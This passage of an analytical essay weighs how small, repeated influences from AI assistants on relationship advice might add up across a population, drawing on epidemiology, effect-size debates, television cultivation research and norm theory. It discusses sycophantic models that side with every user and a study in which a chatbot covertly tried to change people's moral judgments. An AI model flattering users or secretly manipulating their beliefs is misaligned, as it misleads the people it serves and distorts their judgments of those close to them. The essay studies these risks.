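Distrust could easily be another exception. If already suspicious users ask about their partners more often and receive more agreement, distrust will rise most among them. In the last row of the table, for example, the suspicious end grows by more than half while the trusting end stays the same size. Penman and Johnson concluded that obesity prevention might need to concentrate on heavier people, which is partly a return to the high-risk strategy. An AI company might reach the same conclusion about its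 most suspicious users.

There is some evidence that harm from chatbots is concentrated in this way. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) describes two studies from OpenAI and MIT that linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness, isolation and emotional dependence. The most isolated participants largely accounted for these links, though their isolation may have led to the heavy use.

The effects may be good for some people and bad for others. Li and colleagues cite research in which social media use was associated with better momentary mood in some teenagers, worse mood in others, and little or no difference in the rest. Parikh and colleagues suggest that moderate AI use might be beneficial and extreme use harmful. If so, a company that made its assistant less supportive for everyone could take something useful from many people to protect a few.

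These are good reasons to look at heavy users separately, but weaker reasons to leave defaults alone, because changing a default affects people in proportion to how much they use the model. Someone who asks about their partner every night will encounter the change far more often than someone who asks once a year. The company also doesn't have to decide who counts as vulnerable.

### Objections to the population strategy

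Bruce Charlton published a critique of Rose in 1995. According to a student's summary on a UMass Boston course page, *Fundamental ideas and basic vocabulary*, he argued that there was no direct evidence for Rose's distinction between causes of cases and causes of incidence. He also rejected the comparison of a population to a patient, and he thought Rose's policies might involve the government too much in individuals' lives while making no difference to their health.

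The first objection seems too strong. Rose noted that migrants tend to acquire the disease rates of the country they move to, which is hard to explain if a population's rate depends only on who is in it. Charlton has a point about the comparison with a patient, since only the people in a population can suffer. But the 600,000 people who cross the line in the example are individuals too, even if nobody can name them. The worry about interference applies at least as well to AI companies, which nobody elected.

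The same course page summarises a 2005 article by Buetow and Docherty, who feared that population thinking would make doctors worse at caring for individual patients. An assistant would likewise be a bad adviser if it answered a woman's question about her marriage partly to influence the national divorce rate. Companies can avoid this by using population figures to choose and check defaults, while each reply still aims to help the person who asked.

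Public health researchers also disagree about whether population strategies widen inequality. As Dockweiler and colleagues explain, Frohlich and Potvin argued that they can, because well-off people are better able to benefit from a new health measure. Capewell and Graham (2010), in *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?*, reply that the high-risk strategy is the one that usually widens the gap. A patient has to turn up for screening, accept the result and keep taking the pills, and poorer patients are more likely to drop out at each stage. By contrast, nobody had to do anything new when the United States added folic acid to cereals, and the gap in folate levels between social groups fell by 67%.

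Capewell and Graham also think the population strategy prevents more deaths. In the UK, treating everyone with at least a 20% risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years would mean treating a quarter of the population, and might cut cardiovascular deaths by about 17%. They cite an estimated 26% reduction from national policies that lowered cholesterol and smoking by just 5%. Manuel and colleagues had favoured the high-risk strategy, but critics said they had assumed that patients would take their pills as reliably as trial participants do. That is a serious flaw if, as Capewell and Graham report, barely half of patients keep taking preventive medicines in the long term.

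The amount of effort a measure demands explains much of the disagreement. *Public health policies and interventions to address health inequities in high-income countries*, a 2026 review of reviews, found that only measures requiring a lot of individual effort had widened inequality. In one trial of nutrition labels, for instance, poorer men chose less nutritious food than richer men did.

By that reasoning, an AI company should correct a bias in its model's default behavior. A warning about flattery, or a setting that turns it off, would mostly help people who read warnings and look through settings. The company would also have to correct the free version, because a correction limited to paying subscribers would leave out the users with the least money.

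## When small influences accumulate, fade or cancel out

The example of the 600,000 extra distrustful users starts from a model that has already raised everyone's distrust by 0.1 standard deviations. One conversation would probably have a much smaller effect. Whether many conversations could produce a shift that large depends on how long each effect lasts and whether different people are influenced in the same direction.

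### The dispute over small effects

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether tiny effects matter, and the best-known example comes from baseball. In *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, Abelson (1985) asked psychology staff and graduate students at Yale to estimate how much of the variance in whether a major-league batter gets a hit on any one turn comes from differences in skill between batters. The median of their 61 answers was 25%.

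The correct answer is about a third of 1%. A player's batting average is the share of turns that end in a hit. Among regular players these averages had a mean of about .270 and a standard deviation of about .025, so the variance due to skill is 0.025². The total variance of an outcome that happens with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*). The share due to skill is therefore

$$\frac{0.025^2}{0.270 \times 0.730} \approx 0.003$$

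Even a star batter fails about two times in three, so one turn at bat is weak evidence of a player's skill. But a regular player bats about 550 times a season, and over that many turns most of the luck evens out. Abelson's figures imply that skill accounts for about 64% of the variance in season batting averages. He concluded that a very small effect can matter a great deal if it builds up in practice, and suggested advertising as a possible example.

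Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, applied this reasoning to everyday life. They consider a correlation of .05 (a *d* of about 0.1 for two equal groups) very small for a single event but potentially important after many. One of their examples is a person who hates their job and comes home each evening slightly more likely to snap at their spouse. Their self-control recovers by morning, so the effect itself never grows, but after nearly 550 working days the extra friction may have damaged the marriage. Nudges from an AI could also cause lasting harm, even if each one fades overnight.

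In *Small Effects* (2022), Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow drew on genetics to argue that complex behaviour probably has a great many small causes, and that journals that demand large effects end up rewarding exaggerated ones. Primbs and colleagues (2022) replied that genetics is a poor analogy for psychology, and that people could use such arguments as a "blanket justification" for any small effect.

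*Not all effects are indispensable* (Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, 2023) examined the 48 works that had cited Götz and colleagues by early 2022. Of these, 31 cited them to defend the importance of some effect, and none considered reasons why the effect might not matter. Anvari and colleagues want researchers to say what would make an effect grow or shrink outside the laboratory. As a warning, they describe programmes to improve marriages in the United States that were based on research with middle-class couples but served poorer ones. The programmes helped at one site, made no difference at six and did harm at another.

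Anvari and colleagues are right that accumulation has to be shown case by case. It seems automatic in baseball because a hit in April still counts in September, but a change in someone's attitude may fade within days.

### What happens when nudges fade

Suppose that each conversation raises a user's distrust by δ, and that a fraction ρ of the accumulated rise survives until the next conversation. After *n* conversations the total is

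$$\delta(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots + \rho^{n-1}) = \delta\,\frac{1-\rho^n}{1-\rho}$$

As *n* grows, the total approaches a ceiling of δ/(1 − ρ). At the ceiling, each conversation adds as much as has faded since the last one. The table gives the totals for a nudge of 0.01 standard deviations, too small for any user to notice.

| Fraction that survives (ρ) | Total after 10 conversations | Total after 50 conversations | Ceiling |
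|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.096 | 0.395 | 1.0 |

The ceiling is very sensitive to the survival rate, ρ. Rates of 0.9 and 0.99 give fairly similar totals after ten conversations, but in the long run the total at 0.99 is ten times larger. An experiment that lasts a week or two therefore can't show whether the eventual effect will be small or large.

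The surviving fraction also depends on how often a person has these conversations. If half of a nudge fades in a week, someone who asks about their partner every day keeps about 91% of the total from one day to the next, and the total can't rise above 0.11. The ceiling is 0.02 for someone who asks once a week, and 0.013, hardly more than a single nudge, at one message every two weeks, the average estimated earlier for ChatGPT users. Fading at this rate would leave most people almost where they started and concentrate the effect on heavy users.

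The nudges may also get weaker. People respond less to a stimulus they have met many times, which psychologists call habituation. If each nudge were 10% weaker than the one before, the total would level off at 0.10 even if none of their effects ever faded. Users who notice that an assistant always takes their side may also start to discount its praise, or even lean the other way to compensate.

Small influences may also accumulate. Li and colleagues point out that repetition can make a claim seem more credible, and that a request may be more persuasive once a user trusts the assistant. They also draw on research into "reinforcing spirals", in which people's views affect their choice of media, which then affects their views. Someone who has grown suspicious of a partner may describe the partner's behaviour more negatively in the next conversation and get a reply that expresses more concern.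 Such spirals don't always escalate, because other experiences can weaken them.

Talking to friends is one such experience. Suppose that 99% of a user's extra distrust would survive until the next conversation, but in the meantime a friend talks them out of a tenth of it, perhaps by mentioning that the sister really was ill. The surviving fraction drops to 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. If this happens after every conversation, the ceiling on the long-run effect in the model falls by more than nine-tenths, from 1.0 to 0.09. This works only if the user still discusses such things with friends, and those friends haven't taken their own view from the same AI.

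### How long one influence lasted

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about whether a chatbot's influence persists. The experiment involved 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, whose average age was 23. Each participant read about eight moderately immoral events, such as a man loudly telling his wife that her dinner tastes awful, and rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating they talked with a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the event again.

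In four of the eight chats, the bot discussed the event and had secret instructions to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the initial rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, and picked a direction at random if it was exactly 5. In the other four chats, a second bot talked about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the participants rated all the events again.

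All 47 participants had given some high ratings that the bot tried to lower. These averaged 7.48 before the chat, 6.98 just after it and 6.81 two weeks later. The 26 who had also given low ratings raised them on average from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of events that participants hadn't discussed changed little on average. Participants found the two bots about equally likeable and convincing, so they probably hadn't noticed that one was trying to persuade them.

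The published effect sizes are very large, and the largest is 2.069 in the abstract but 2.269 in the text. Dividing the change after two weeks by the typical spread of the ratings gives about 0.7 for the lowered ratings and 0.9 for the raised ones. Both are still far larger than most effects in psychology. The abstract describes the effects as strengthening over the two weeks, but the second and third ratings did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

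The immediate effect is probably real, but its persistence is less certain. The bot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and unusually high or low ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer a second time (regression to the mean). Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking at events that participants had rated above 5 but not discussed. These ratings didn't fall significantly during the session, but they had fallen two weeks later, while the ratings that the bot had lowered stayed about the same. The gap between the two sets of ratings therefore narrowed, as it would if the bot's influence were fading, although Teng and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of persistence.

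The neutral chats are another weakness, because thinking about an event for five minutes might moderate a harsh judgment even without a persuasive bot. A better control would have been a bot that discussed the same event without trying to sway the judgment either way.

The bot's effect on how much punishment participants thought each person deserved did fade. It shifted these ratings modestly at first, but two weeks later the overall shift had gone, although the ratings it had tried to make stricter showed a delayed rise. Teng and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Huang, Kendrick and Yu, in which people's conformity to others' opinions lasted no more than three days. Such a brief influence would not build up in someone who asks for advice once a fortnight. If the shifts in moral judgment did last in full, ρ over the same fortnight would be close to 1.

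### Persuasion and ordinary advice

The bot in the Hong Kong experiment was instructed to change people's minds, and it always argued against their first reaction. Ordinary assistants have no such instructions, and a sycophantic one would instead give someone who already thinks an act is terrible more reasons to think so. The experiment shows that a short conversation designed to change someone's moral judgment can do so, but it doesn't measure how much ordinary advice changes people's judgments.

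*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), a study of ordinary advice, found no difference in donations between participants advised by an AI, by another person or by no one. Participants judged the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But when advisers suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. The human advisers came from the same population as the people they advised, so they tended to think alike. The AI made similar suggestions by accommodating each user's perspective, and advice changes very little when it recommends what someone was already going to do.

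This is mildly reassuring, but a finding about donations may not apply to marriages, and an unchanged average can hide a wider spread, as in the earlier example of distrust. An experiment of ordinary size also couldn't rule out an effect of 0.01 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting one, researchers would need about 157,000 people in each group, which is beyond most universities but easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

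### One adviser for everybody

Biases in advice can cancel out across a population, but only if advisers don't share them. Suppose that *N* advisers each push the person they advise. The pushes have a variance of σ² and average zero over all possible advisers, and any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average push is

$$\frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)r\sigma^2}{N^2} = \frac{\sigma^2\,(1 + (N-1)r)}{N}$$

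As the number of advisers grows, the variance shrinks toward *r*σ², which is zero if the advisers are independent and positive if they have something in common.

Suppose a million people each ask a different friend about a partner's late nights, and the friends' pushes vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. Gloomy and cheerful pushes mostly cancel, so the average push will typically be about 0.0002. If everyone instead asks the same model, and its bias is half that of a typical friend, the average push is 0.1, or 500 times larger, even though each person has a less biased adviser. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a related result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent judgments would.

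The example understates the harm friends can do in two ways. Their influences cancel out only on average, so people with gloomy friends still end up more distrustful. Those influences are also far from independent, since friends grow up in the same culture, watch the same series and mostly take their friend's side. With a correlation of just 0.1 between their pushes, the average push would typically be about 0.06, which is not much smaller than the model's.

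Consistency also matters over time. If 99% of the accumulated effect remains from one push to the next, pushes of 0.01 in the same direction build toward a total of 1.0. If their directions are random, the total is typically only about 0.07 from zero. A bias that changes with each new version of a model is therefore less worrying than one that every version shares. Sycophancy might be a shared bias if developers keep training on what raters like.

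### How similar different models' answers are

People use models from different companies, so the models' biases could partly cancel out. How much they cancel depends on how similar the models are, and recent attempts to measure that similarity are hard to interpret.

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Two models from one company wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

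Those scores are high partly because the answers share a topic. Jiang and colleagues report scores of only 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but those pairs mostly answer different requests, so they differ in topic as well as in ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. Some convergence remained after allowing for this. Pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs chosen for their different ideas.

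When Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, 80% of the metaphors about time compared it to a river. People may be no more original. The researchers started to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that a language model had written most of them. They also found that rewording the request made answers more varied by most measures, though it didn't clearly increase the number of distinct ideas. A company could make that kind of change for all its users through the system prompt.

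Forecasting studies have measured correlations that can be put directly into the formula. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. At these correlations, averaging the three models reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters would. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model, which made ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

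These correlations probably overstate how much the models' biases have in common. When something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so human experts' errors would also be correlated. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on the models and questions chosen.

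Models agree on most moral cases and split on the rest. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 scenarios to models from five companies, and the models were unanimous on 79. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.78 overall but only 0.08 on the other 21. The second score was bound to be low, because Madur chose those 21 for the models' disagreement. But philosophers also dispute many of those cases, and many questions about relationships are disputed too.

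The most relevant study, *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026), compared advice from four fairly cheap models with the top-voted human replies to 11,565 posts on Reddit's relationship advice forum. The models often disagreed about what was wrong. When they sorted the posts into 70 kinds of problem, all four chose the same one for only 17.8% of posts. In one post, a 19-year-old with severe anxiety about large groups wrote that her boyfriend insisted on spending every weekend with his family. One model classified this as a boundary violation, while the other three chose unequal effort, family disapproval and family conflict.

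The models' manner was much more uniform. They validated feelings, hedged and suggested reflection, whereas Reddit's commenters told people what to do. On 153 posts, many of them about abuse or infidelity, at least 70% of the comments leaned toward leaving. The models recommended leaving on these posts about half as often as the top human replies did. Reddit's voters reward drastic advice, so the models' advice probably differs less from an ordinary friend's. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of flattery by AI models, found similar uniformity. Personal advice from the models it tested was consistently closer than human advice to four stock themes (self-care, professional help, talking openly and deep breathing), though how much closer varied by model.

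If these findings hold for the models people use most, biases about who is at fault may partly cancel out between companies, but a shared habit of recommending patience and a therapist would not. This habit is nearly the opposite of the bias in the earlier hypothetical model, which flagged warning signs too often. For a couple who quarrel about money, a bias toward patience may well be better than Reddit's advice, but not for someone whose partner is violent.

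## What television research found about slow changes in belief

Researchers faced a similar problem with television. A person who watches crime dramas for hours a day over many years might come to think strangers are more dangerous than they are, even though no single drama makes anyone afraid of them. The communication scholar George Gerbner used the term cultivation for this slow shaping of beliefs by long exposure to consistent media messages. Researchers have since published hundreds of studies of cultivation, and most of their disputes would come up again in any study of chatbots.

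### How cultivation research works

Gerbner's project began in 1967 with a study of violence for a US national commission, and he set out the theory with Larry Gross in 1976. They thought the usual method of comparing people before and after a message was wrong for television, because nearly everyone had watched it for years and its main effect might be to keep beliefs as they were. "How do you measure no change?" Gerbner asked in remarks published by the Media Education Foundation.

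Gerbner, Gross and three colleagues describe their three-part method in a chapter of *Media Effects* (Bryant and Zillmann, 2002). The first part, institutional process analysis, examines the policies that determine what television broadcasts. The second, message system analysis, records what television as a whole shows. Each year the researchers sampled a week of network drama and noted who appeared in it and what happened to them. By 2000 they had covered more than 46,000 characters.

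The last part, cultivation analysis, is a survey of viewers. Researchers ask people about the real world without mentioning television. They then check whether heavy viewers give the "television answer", the one that matches what is on screen, more often than light viewers of similar age, education and so on.

Some of the survey questions are about facts. One asked whether a person's chance of involvement in violence in any given week was closer to one in ten or one in a hundred. The researchers counted one in ten as the television answer. According to *Violence Profile No. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980), 30% of characters in prime-time drama committed or suffered violence. Potter (1994), in *Cultivation Theory and Research*, points out that both answers are wrong. Even the highest crime figure that Gerbner and colleagues cite, 3.3 violent crimes a year per 100 people, works out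 at about 1 in 1,600 a week. People who gave the supposedly realistic answer also greatly overestimated the risk, unless they were counting minor scuffles as violence.

Other questions are about attitudes. Viewers may draw conclusions about whether people are trustworthy from the violence in television drama, even though it contains no statistics on the subject. The "Mean World Index" measures these conclusions with questions about whether most people would take advantage of you if they could, whether you can't be too careful in dealing with them, and whether they mostly look out for themselves. An assistant might encourage this kind of distrust in someone whose sister keeps cancelling visits.

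Attitudes and factual beliefs don't always change together. *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas* compared yearly changes in television violence from 1972 to 2010 with yearly changes in American public opinion. More television violence predicted more fear of crime but not higher estimates of local crime. If television caused the fear, it did so without giving people a false belief that someone could correct.

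Television viewing can also be linked to attitudes without being linked to behaviour. In one study that the *Media Effects* chapter describes, adolescents who watched more television had more traditional views about which chores were for girls and which were for boys, but the amount they watched was unrelated to who did the chores.

### A worked example

The "cultivation differential" is the percentage of heavy viewers who give the television answer minus the percentage of light viewers who do. The *Media Effects* chapter gives figures for the Mean World Index from a large national survey in the 1980s. Respondents scored high if they agreed with at least two of the index's three distrustful statements.

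| Education | Light viewers with a high score | Heavy viewers with a high score | Cultivation differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| No college | 53% | 53% | 0 points |
| Some college | 28% | 43% | 15 points |
| Gap between the two groups | 25 points | 10 points | |

If distrust follows a bell curve, the 15 points equal about 0.4 standard deviations, twice what is conventionally called a small effect. But the difference appears only among people who had been to college.

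Gerbner's group found that heavy television viewers from different backgrounds resemble one another more than light viewers do, a pattern they called "mainstreaming". In surveys from the 1990s, 70% of Republicans who watched little television called themselves conservative, compared with 50% of those who watched a lot. Among Democrats, 48% of light viewers and 36% of heavy viewers called themselves liberal. Heavy viewers in both parties were more likely to call themselves moderate.

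Gerbner and colleagues also proposed "resonance", in which television influences viewers more when its message matches their own lives. People in high-crime neighbourhoods see violence on the screen and hear about it in their street, so they get what the group calls a "double-dose".

Each idea is plausible, but together they can explain almost any result. If television has little effect on people who are already fearful, that could be mainstreaming, while a large effect could be resonance. The ideas are therefore much more convincing when researchers predict in advance which groups will show which pattern.

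### How strong the link is

Michael Morgan and James Shanahan, two of Gerbner's collaborators, combined the available studies in 1997 and found an average correlation of about 0.09 between how much television people watched and how closely their answers matched the world it showed. In 2021, working with Erik Hermann, they combined 3,842 results from 406 samples and got 0.107. The figure had hardly changed over five decades, despite the arrival of cable and streaming.

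A correlation of 0.1 means that viewing accounts for about 1% of the variation in people's answers. For two groups of equal size, it corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations (*d*) between their averages. If television caused the whole difference and affected only the half of the population that watched more, it would raise the population's average by 0.1 standard deviations. The same shift put 600,000 more people over the line in the earlier example of distrust.

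Gerbner's group defended small effects on similar grounds, comparing them to a drop of a few degrees in average temperature, which can bring an ice age, and to the tiny share of votes that decided the 2000 US presidential election. They also argued that comparing light and heavy viewers understates television's influence, because even light viewers may watch several hours a day and live among people who watch more. Rose's example of soft water in Scotland illustrates the same problem.

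These points matter only if television causes the difference. Most of the studies surveyed people once, so combining thousands of them gives a precise average correlation but doesn't show what causes it. The 2021 analysis also found larger effects in smaller samples. That often happens when researchers are less likely to publish small studies that find nothing, so 0.107 may be slightly too high.

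### The case against, and the replies

Heavy viewers differ from light viewers in many ways. For example, they tend to have less money and education, and people with less of either tend to be more distrustful. Critics therefore asked how much of the link would remain if researchers compared people who were alike in these respects.

Around 1980 two sociologists, Paul Hirsch and Michael Hughes, reanalysed survey data that Gerbner's group had used. Hughes found that the link between viewing and alienation seemed to disappear when he controlled for several characteristics at once. Hirsch found that people who watched no television were the most fearful and alienated. If television causes fear, they should have been the least fearful. Non-viewers were unusual, though, so they may have had other reasons to feel cut off.

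Gerbner and colleagues replied that an overall link of zero can hide a real link in some groups. They split the sample by education and found a correlation of 0.14 between viewing and alienation among people with some college, which remained after eight controls. For everyone else it was close to zero. This fits mainstreaming, since educated people were the least alienated to begin with. But the result comes from about 240 people, barely reached statistical significance, and emerged only when the researchers divided the sample after the overall link had turned out to be zero. It is weak support for the theory, though reasonable to test in a new study.

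Other cultivation results hold up better when researchers control for other factors. According to Potter, controls usually shrink the correlations only a little. In one study by Gerbner's group, six controls lowered the median correlation from 0.16 to about 0.10. Factors the researchers didn't measure, such as shyness or poor health, could still explain the remaining correlation.

Potter himself criticized how researchers divide viewers into light, medium and heavy. Some counted two hours a day as light viewing, while others counted it as medium. When he grouped the same people in several different ways, he could get almost any pattern, and the relationship between viewing and belief was never a straight line. He still thought there was ample evidence of a weak link.

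The direction of cause is harder to establish. Television may make people anxious, or anxious people may stay in and watch television. Gerbner's group called the question of which comes first "misleading and irrelevant", because people are born into a world full of television, and viewing is part of how they live as well as an influence on it. This is a fair description of a culture, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to make television less violent, which would do little for anxious people if their anxiety came first.

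The group had some evidence about timing. They questioned the same New Jersey schoolchildren in successive years and reported that heavy viewers became more apprehensive over time. The study of television violence from 1972 to 2010 also helps because it tracks changes in what was on screen and doesn't depend on who chose to watch. But it can't rule out that a public mood both made people fearful and gave them a taste for crime dramas.

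The link between viewing and fear or mistrust also depends partly on the country. *Revisiting Cultivation as a Gravitational Process* (Mustafaj and Van den Bulck, 2021) found this in surveys of more than 51,000 people in 27 countries. A result from the United States may therefore not hold elsewhere, even for the same programmes.

Heavy viewers probably see the world slightly more as television presents it than light viewers do, but nobody knows how much of this difference television causes.

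### Soap operas, cable television and teenage births

Better evidence about cause comes from places that received a channel at different times. If birth rates fall soon after a signal reaches one town, but not yet in similar towns still waiting for it, differences in who likes television can't explain the fall.

*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) studied the gradual expansion of the Globo network in Brazil. Globo had an effective monopoly on the country's soap operas, and the families in them were much smaller than real ones. Census data from 1970 to 1991 showed that women in areas with a Globo signal had fewer children. The effect was strongest among poorer women and in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that women stopped having children sooner.

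They put the fall at about half a percentage point in a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year, or roughly 5%. Since the chance was about 10% to begin with, the effect size is

$$d \approx \frac{0.005}{\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90}} \approx 0.017$$

This is far below the conventional threshold for a small effect and, like skill in baseball, almost impossible to see on any one occasion. But if it lasted for thirty years of each woman's life, it would add up to 150 fewer births per thousand women.

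La Ferrara and colleagues report that the result doesn't seem to be due to any tendency for Globo to expand first into areas that were already modernising. They also provide evidence that the soap operas had an effect beyond that of having a television. This matters because a television alone could lower the birth rate by giving couples something else to do in the evening.

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) followed women in rural India over three years as cable television reached some of their villages. In the villages that got cable, women reported more autonomy, accepted wife beating in fewer situations, and were less likely to want their next child to be a boy. Some of these effects were as large as the difference associated with about five more years of education, and they moved rural attitudes much closer to urban ones.

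One worry is that the women had learned from television what an educated interviewer would like to hear. But Jensen and Oster also found that more girls enrolled in school and that women had fewer children, mainly because they left longer gaps between births. Polite answers are less likely to explain these changes. Villages that got cable may have differed in other ways from those that didn't, but Jensen and Oster argue that the two groups were not already following different trends before cable arrived.

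The effects in India appeared within a few years, much faster than the word "cultivation" suggests. This may be because the lives on screen were so unlike those in the villages. If so, a chatbot that gives much the same advice as a user's friends is likely to change the user's beliefs less.

The third well-known case is more doubtful. *16 and Pregnant*, an MTV reality series that began in 2009, followed teenagers through pregnancy and early motherhood. In 2015 the economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine estimated that it had reduced teenage births in the United States by 4.3% over its first 18 months. They also found that the show led to more online searches and tweets about birth control and abortion.

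Kearney and Levine compared areas where MTV was already popular with areas where it wasn't, because the series started everywhere at the same time and they couldn't compare places that got it early with places that got it late. Their method works only if teenage births would have followed parallel trends in both groups of areas without the series.

David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner showed that this was probably not the case. When they allowed areas with different unemployment rates or racial make-up to follow different trends, the effect disappeared. They also found an apparent effect on births before the series had started. Their criticism seems to refute the 4.3% figure, though the series may still have put some teenagers off having a baby.

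AI companies could easily run into the same difficulty. If a new model reaches every user on the same day, researchers can still compare heavy users with light ones before and after the change, but the two groups' lives may already have been diverging.

Many people would welcome most of the changes in these three cases. Fewer women thinking it acceptable for a husband to beat his wife is an improvement by any of the standards discussed earlier. Smaller families are more debatable, since a grandmother in Brazil might have regretted them even if her daughters were glad. The studies in Brazil and India are good evidence that media can change family life across a population, which makes similar effects from AI more believable, but they give no reason to expect those effects to be bad.

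### What carries over to chatbots

Television showed everyone the same stories, while a chatbot responds to each user's own account of events. Two sisters who complain about each other to the same model may come away with opposite ideas of who was at fault. Cultivation would require millions of different conversations to have something in common.

Gerbner's group was interested in what remains of television when "individual and program-specific differences cancel each other out". The likeliest equivalent in chatbot replies is the model's default behaviour. One could look for it by ignoring details specific to each conversation, such as late nights, a forgotten birthday or a difficult mother-in-law. Van Nuenen's study of relationship advice found a common habit of validating feelings, hedging and suggesting reflection.

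If that habit cultivates anything, heavy users should be more likely than light users to think this is how sensible people handle conflict. People from families that shout and from families that never mention feelings might both move toward it, which would be a form of mainstreaming.

Sycophancy would produce a different pattern. A model that tells both sisters they are right pushes them further apart, so a survey asking whether older or younger sisters are usually to blame would find no difference between heavy and light users. Yet the model has told both sisters that the other person is the problem. If this gave heavy users a "mean world" view, it would be of the people closest to them. To detect it, researchers would have to ask respondents about themselves, for example how often they were mainly at fault in their last few quarrels.

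We can't use cultivation research to estimate how large such effects would be, because exposure is so different. Around 2000, the television in a typical American home was on for about seven hours a day, whereas the average ChatGPT user asks about relationships only occasionally. But a chatbot's reply is about the user's own marriage, and the user may act on it that evening.

Gerbner and Gross expected television to have the most influence on beliefs about subjects that people had little chance to learn about first-hand. Most people know their own partner far better than an AI does, but they know much less about what other couples do in private. Chatbots might therefore influence what users think is normal in a relationship more than what they think of their own partner.

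It would be even harder to establish cause for chatbots than for television. People switch on the television out of habit, but they often ask for advice about a partner because something has gone wrong, so heavy users would probably be more distrustful than light users even if the advice had no effect. Today's adults also grew up without chatbots, so researchers can't dismiss the question of whether the distrust or the chatbot use came first by arguing that users were exposed from birth.

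Social media is a closer comparison to chatbots than television is. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023), in *Cultivation and social media*, combined 460 results from 66 samples and found an average correlation of 0.123 between use and various attitudes and beliefs. The link was weaker in studies that measured active use, and stronger for specific kinds of content than for social media use in general. The effect might therefore be weaker for chatbots, whose users have to type to get a reply, and stronger for people who mostly ask about their relationships. Neither inference is safe, because active social media use usually means posting and commenting, which is quite unlike asking for advice.

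These analyses cover television and social media, so neither measures a cultivation effect for chatbots. A direct test would examine a large sample of replies to find their common message, then compare the beliefs of heavy and light users. Even a clear difference would be open to Hirsch and Hughes's objections. A company could run a better test by introducing a new default in some regions a few months before others, much as Globo did by accident with its soap operas.

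## How private influence becomes a change in social norms

It is harder for a chatbot to change a social norm than to change people's minds, because people talk to chatbots alone. A woman in rural India who watched cable television, by contrast, could assume that her neighbours had seen the same programmes. Suppose that conversations with an AI persuade most people in an office that apologising for small mistakes is pointless. If each of them still believes that their colleagues apologise and would think badly of anyone who didn't, they will all keep apologising.

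### What a norm consists of

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has worked out in detail how norms depend on beliefs about other people. Unlike a physical object such as a chair, a norm would stop existing if everyone lost their beliefs about it. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, imagines a member of a motorcycle gang who is suddenly the last person on Earth. The gang's red bandanna is still in their pocket, but it no longer means anything, because nobody is left to admire it or take offence if they leave it off.

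On this account, a social norm is a rule that people prefer to follow if they have two kinds of expectations. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* explains that empirical expectations are about how other people behave and will behave, and normative expectations are about what other people think one should do. Someone who would follow a rule regardless of what others did or thought is acting on a moral conviction.

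A person's own opinion of the rule seems to be a poor guide to what they do. Bicchieri reports that many psychological studies find no correlation between people's convictions and their behaviour, even for convictions learned in childhood, such as honesty. What people think their group believes predicts their behaviour more reliably.

Bicchieri uses game theory to show why a norm can outlast people's private support for it. Her general argument also applies to apologies. Suppose both partners want to make up after a quarrel, but each would rather the other apologised. The table ranks the four possible outcomes from one partner's point of view.

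| What happens | Without a norm | With a norm of apologising |
|---|---|---|
| Both apologise | Second best | Best |
| Only the other person apologises | Best | Third best |
| Neither apologises | Third best | Second best |
| Only you apologise | Worst | Worst |

Without a norm, you do better by refusing to apologise, whatever the other person does. A norm makes refusing less attractive because people disapprove of it, so your best choice becomes whatever you expect the other person to do. There are then two stable outcomes, one where everyone apologises and one where nobody does.

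Norms can resist change for a long time and then change quickly, as norms about smoking and sex have, because people's behavior depends partly on what they expect of others. People who privately stop valuing apologies will keep making them as long as they expect others to, and even people who value apologies may stop making them once they expect none in return. Conversations with an AI would therefore change the norm only if they changed what people expect of one another.

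### A radio soap opera in Rwanda

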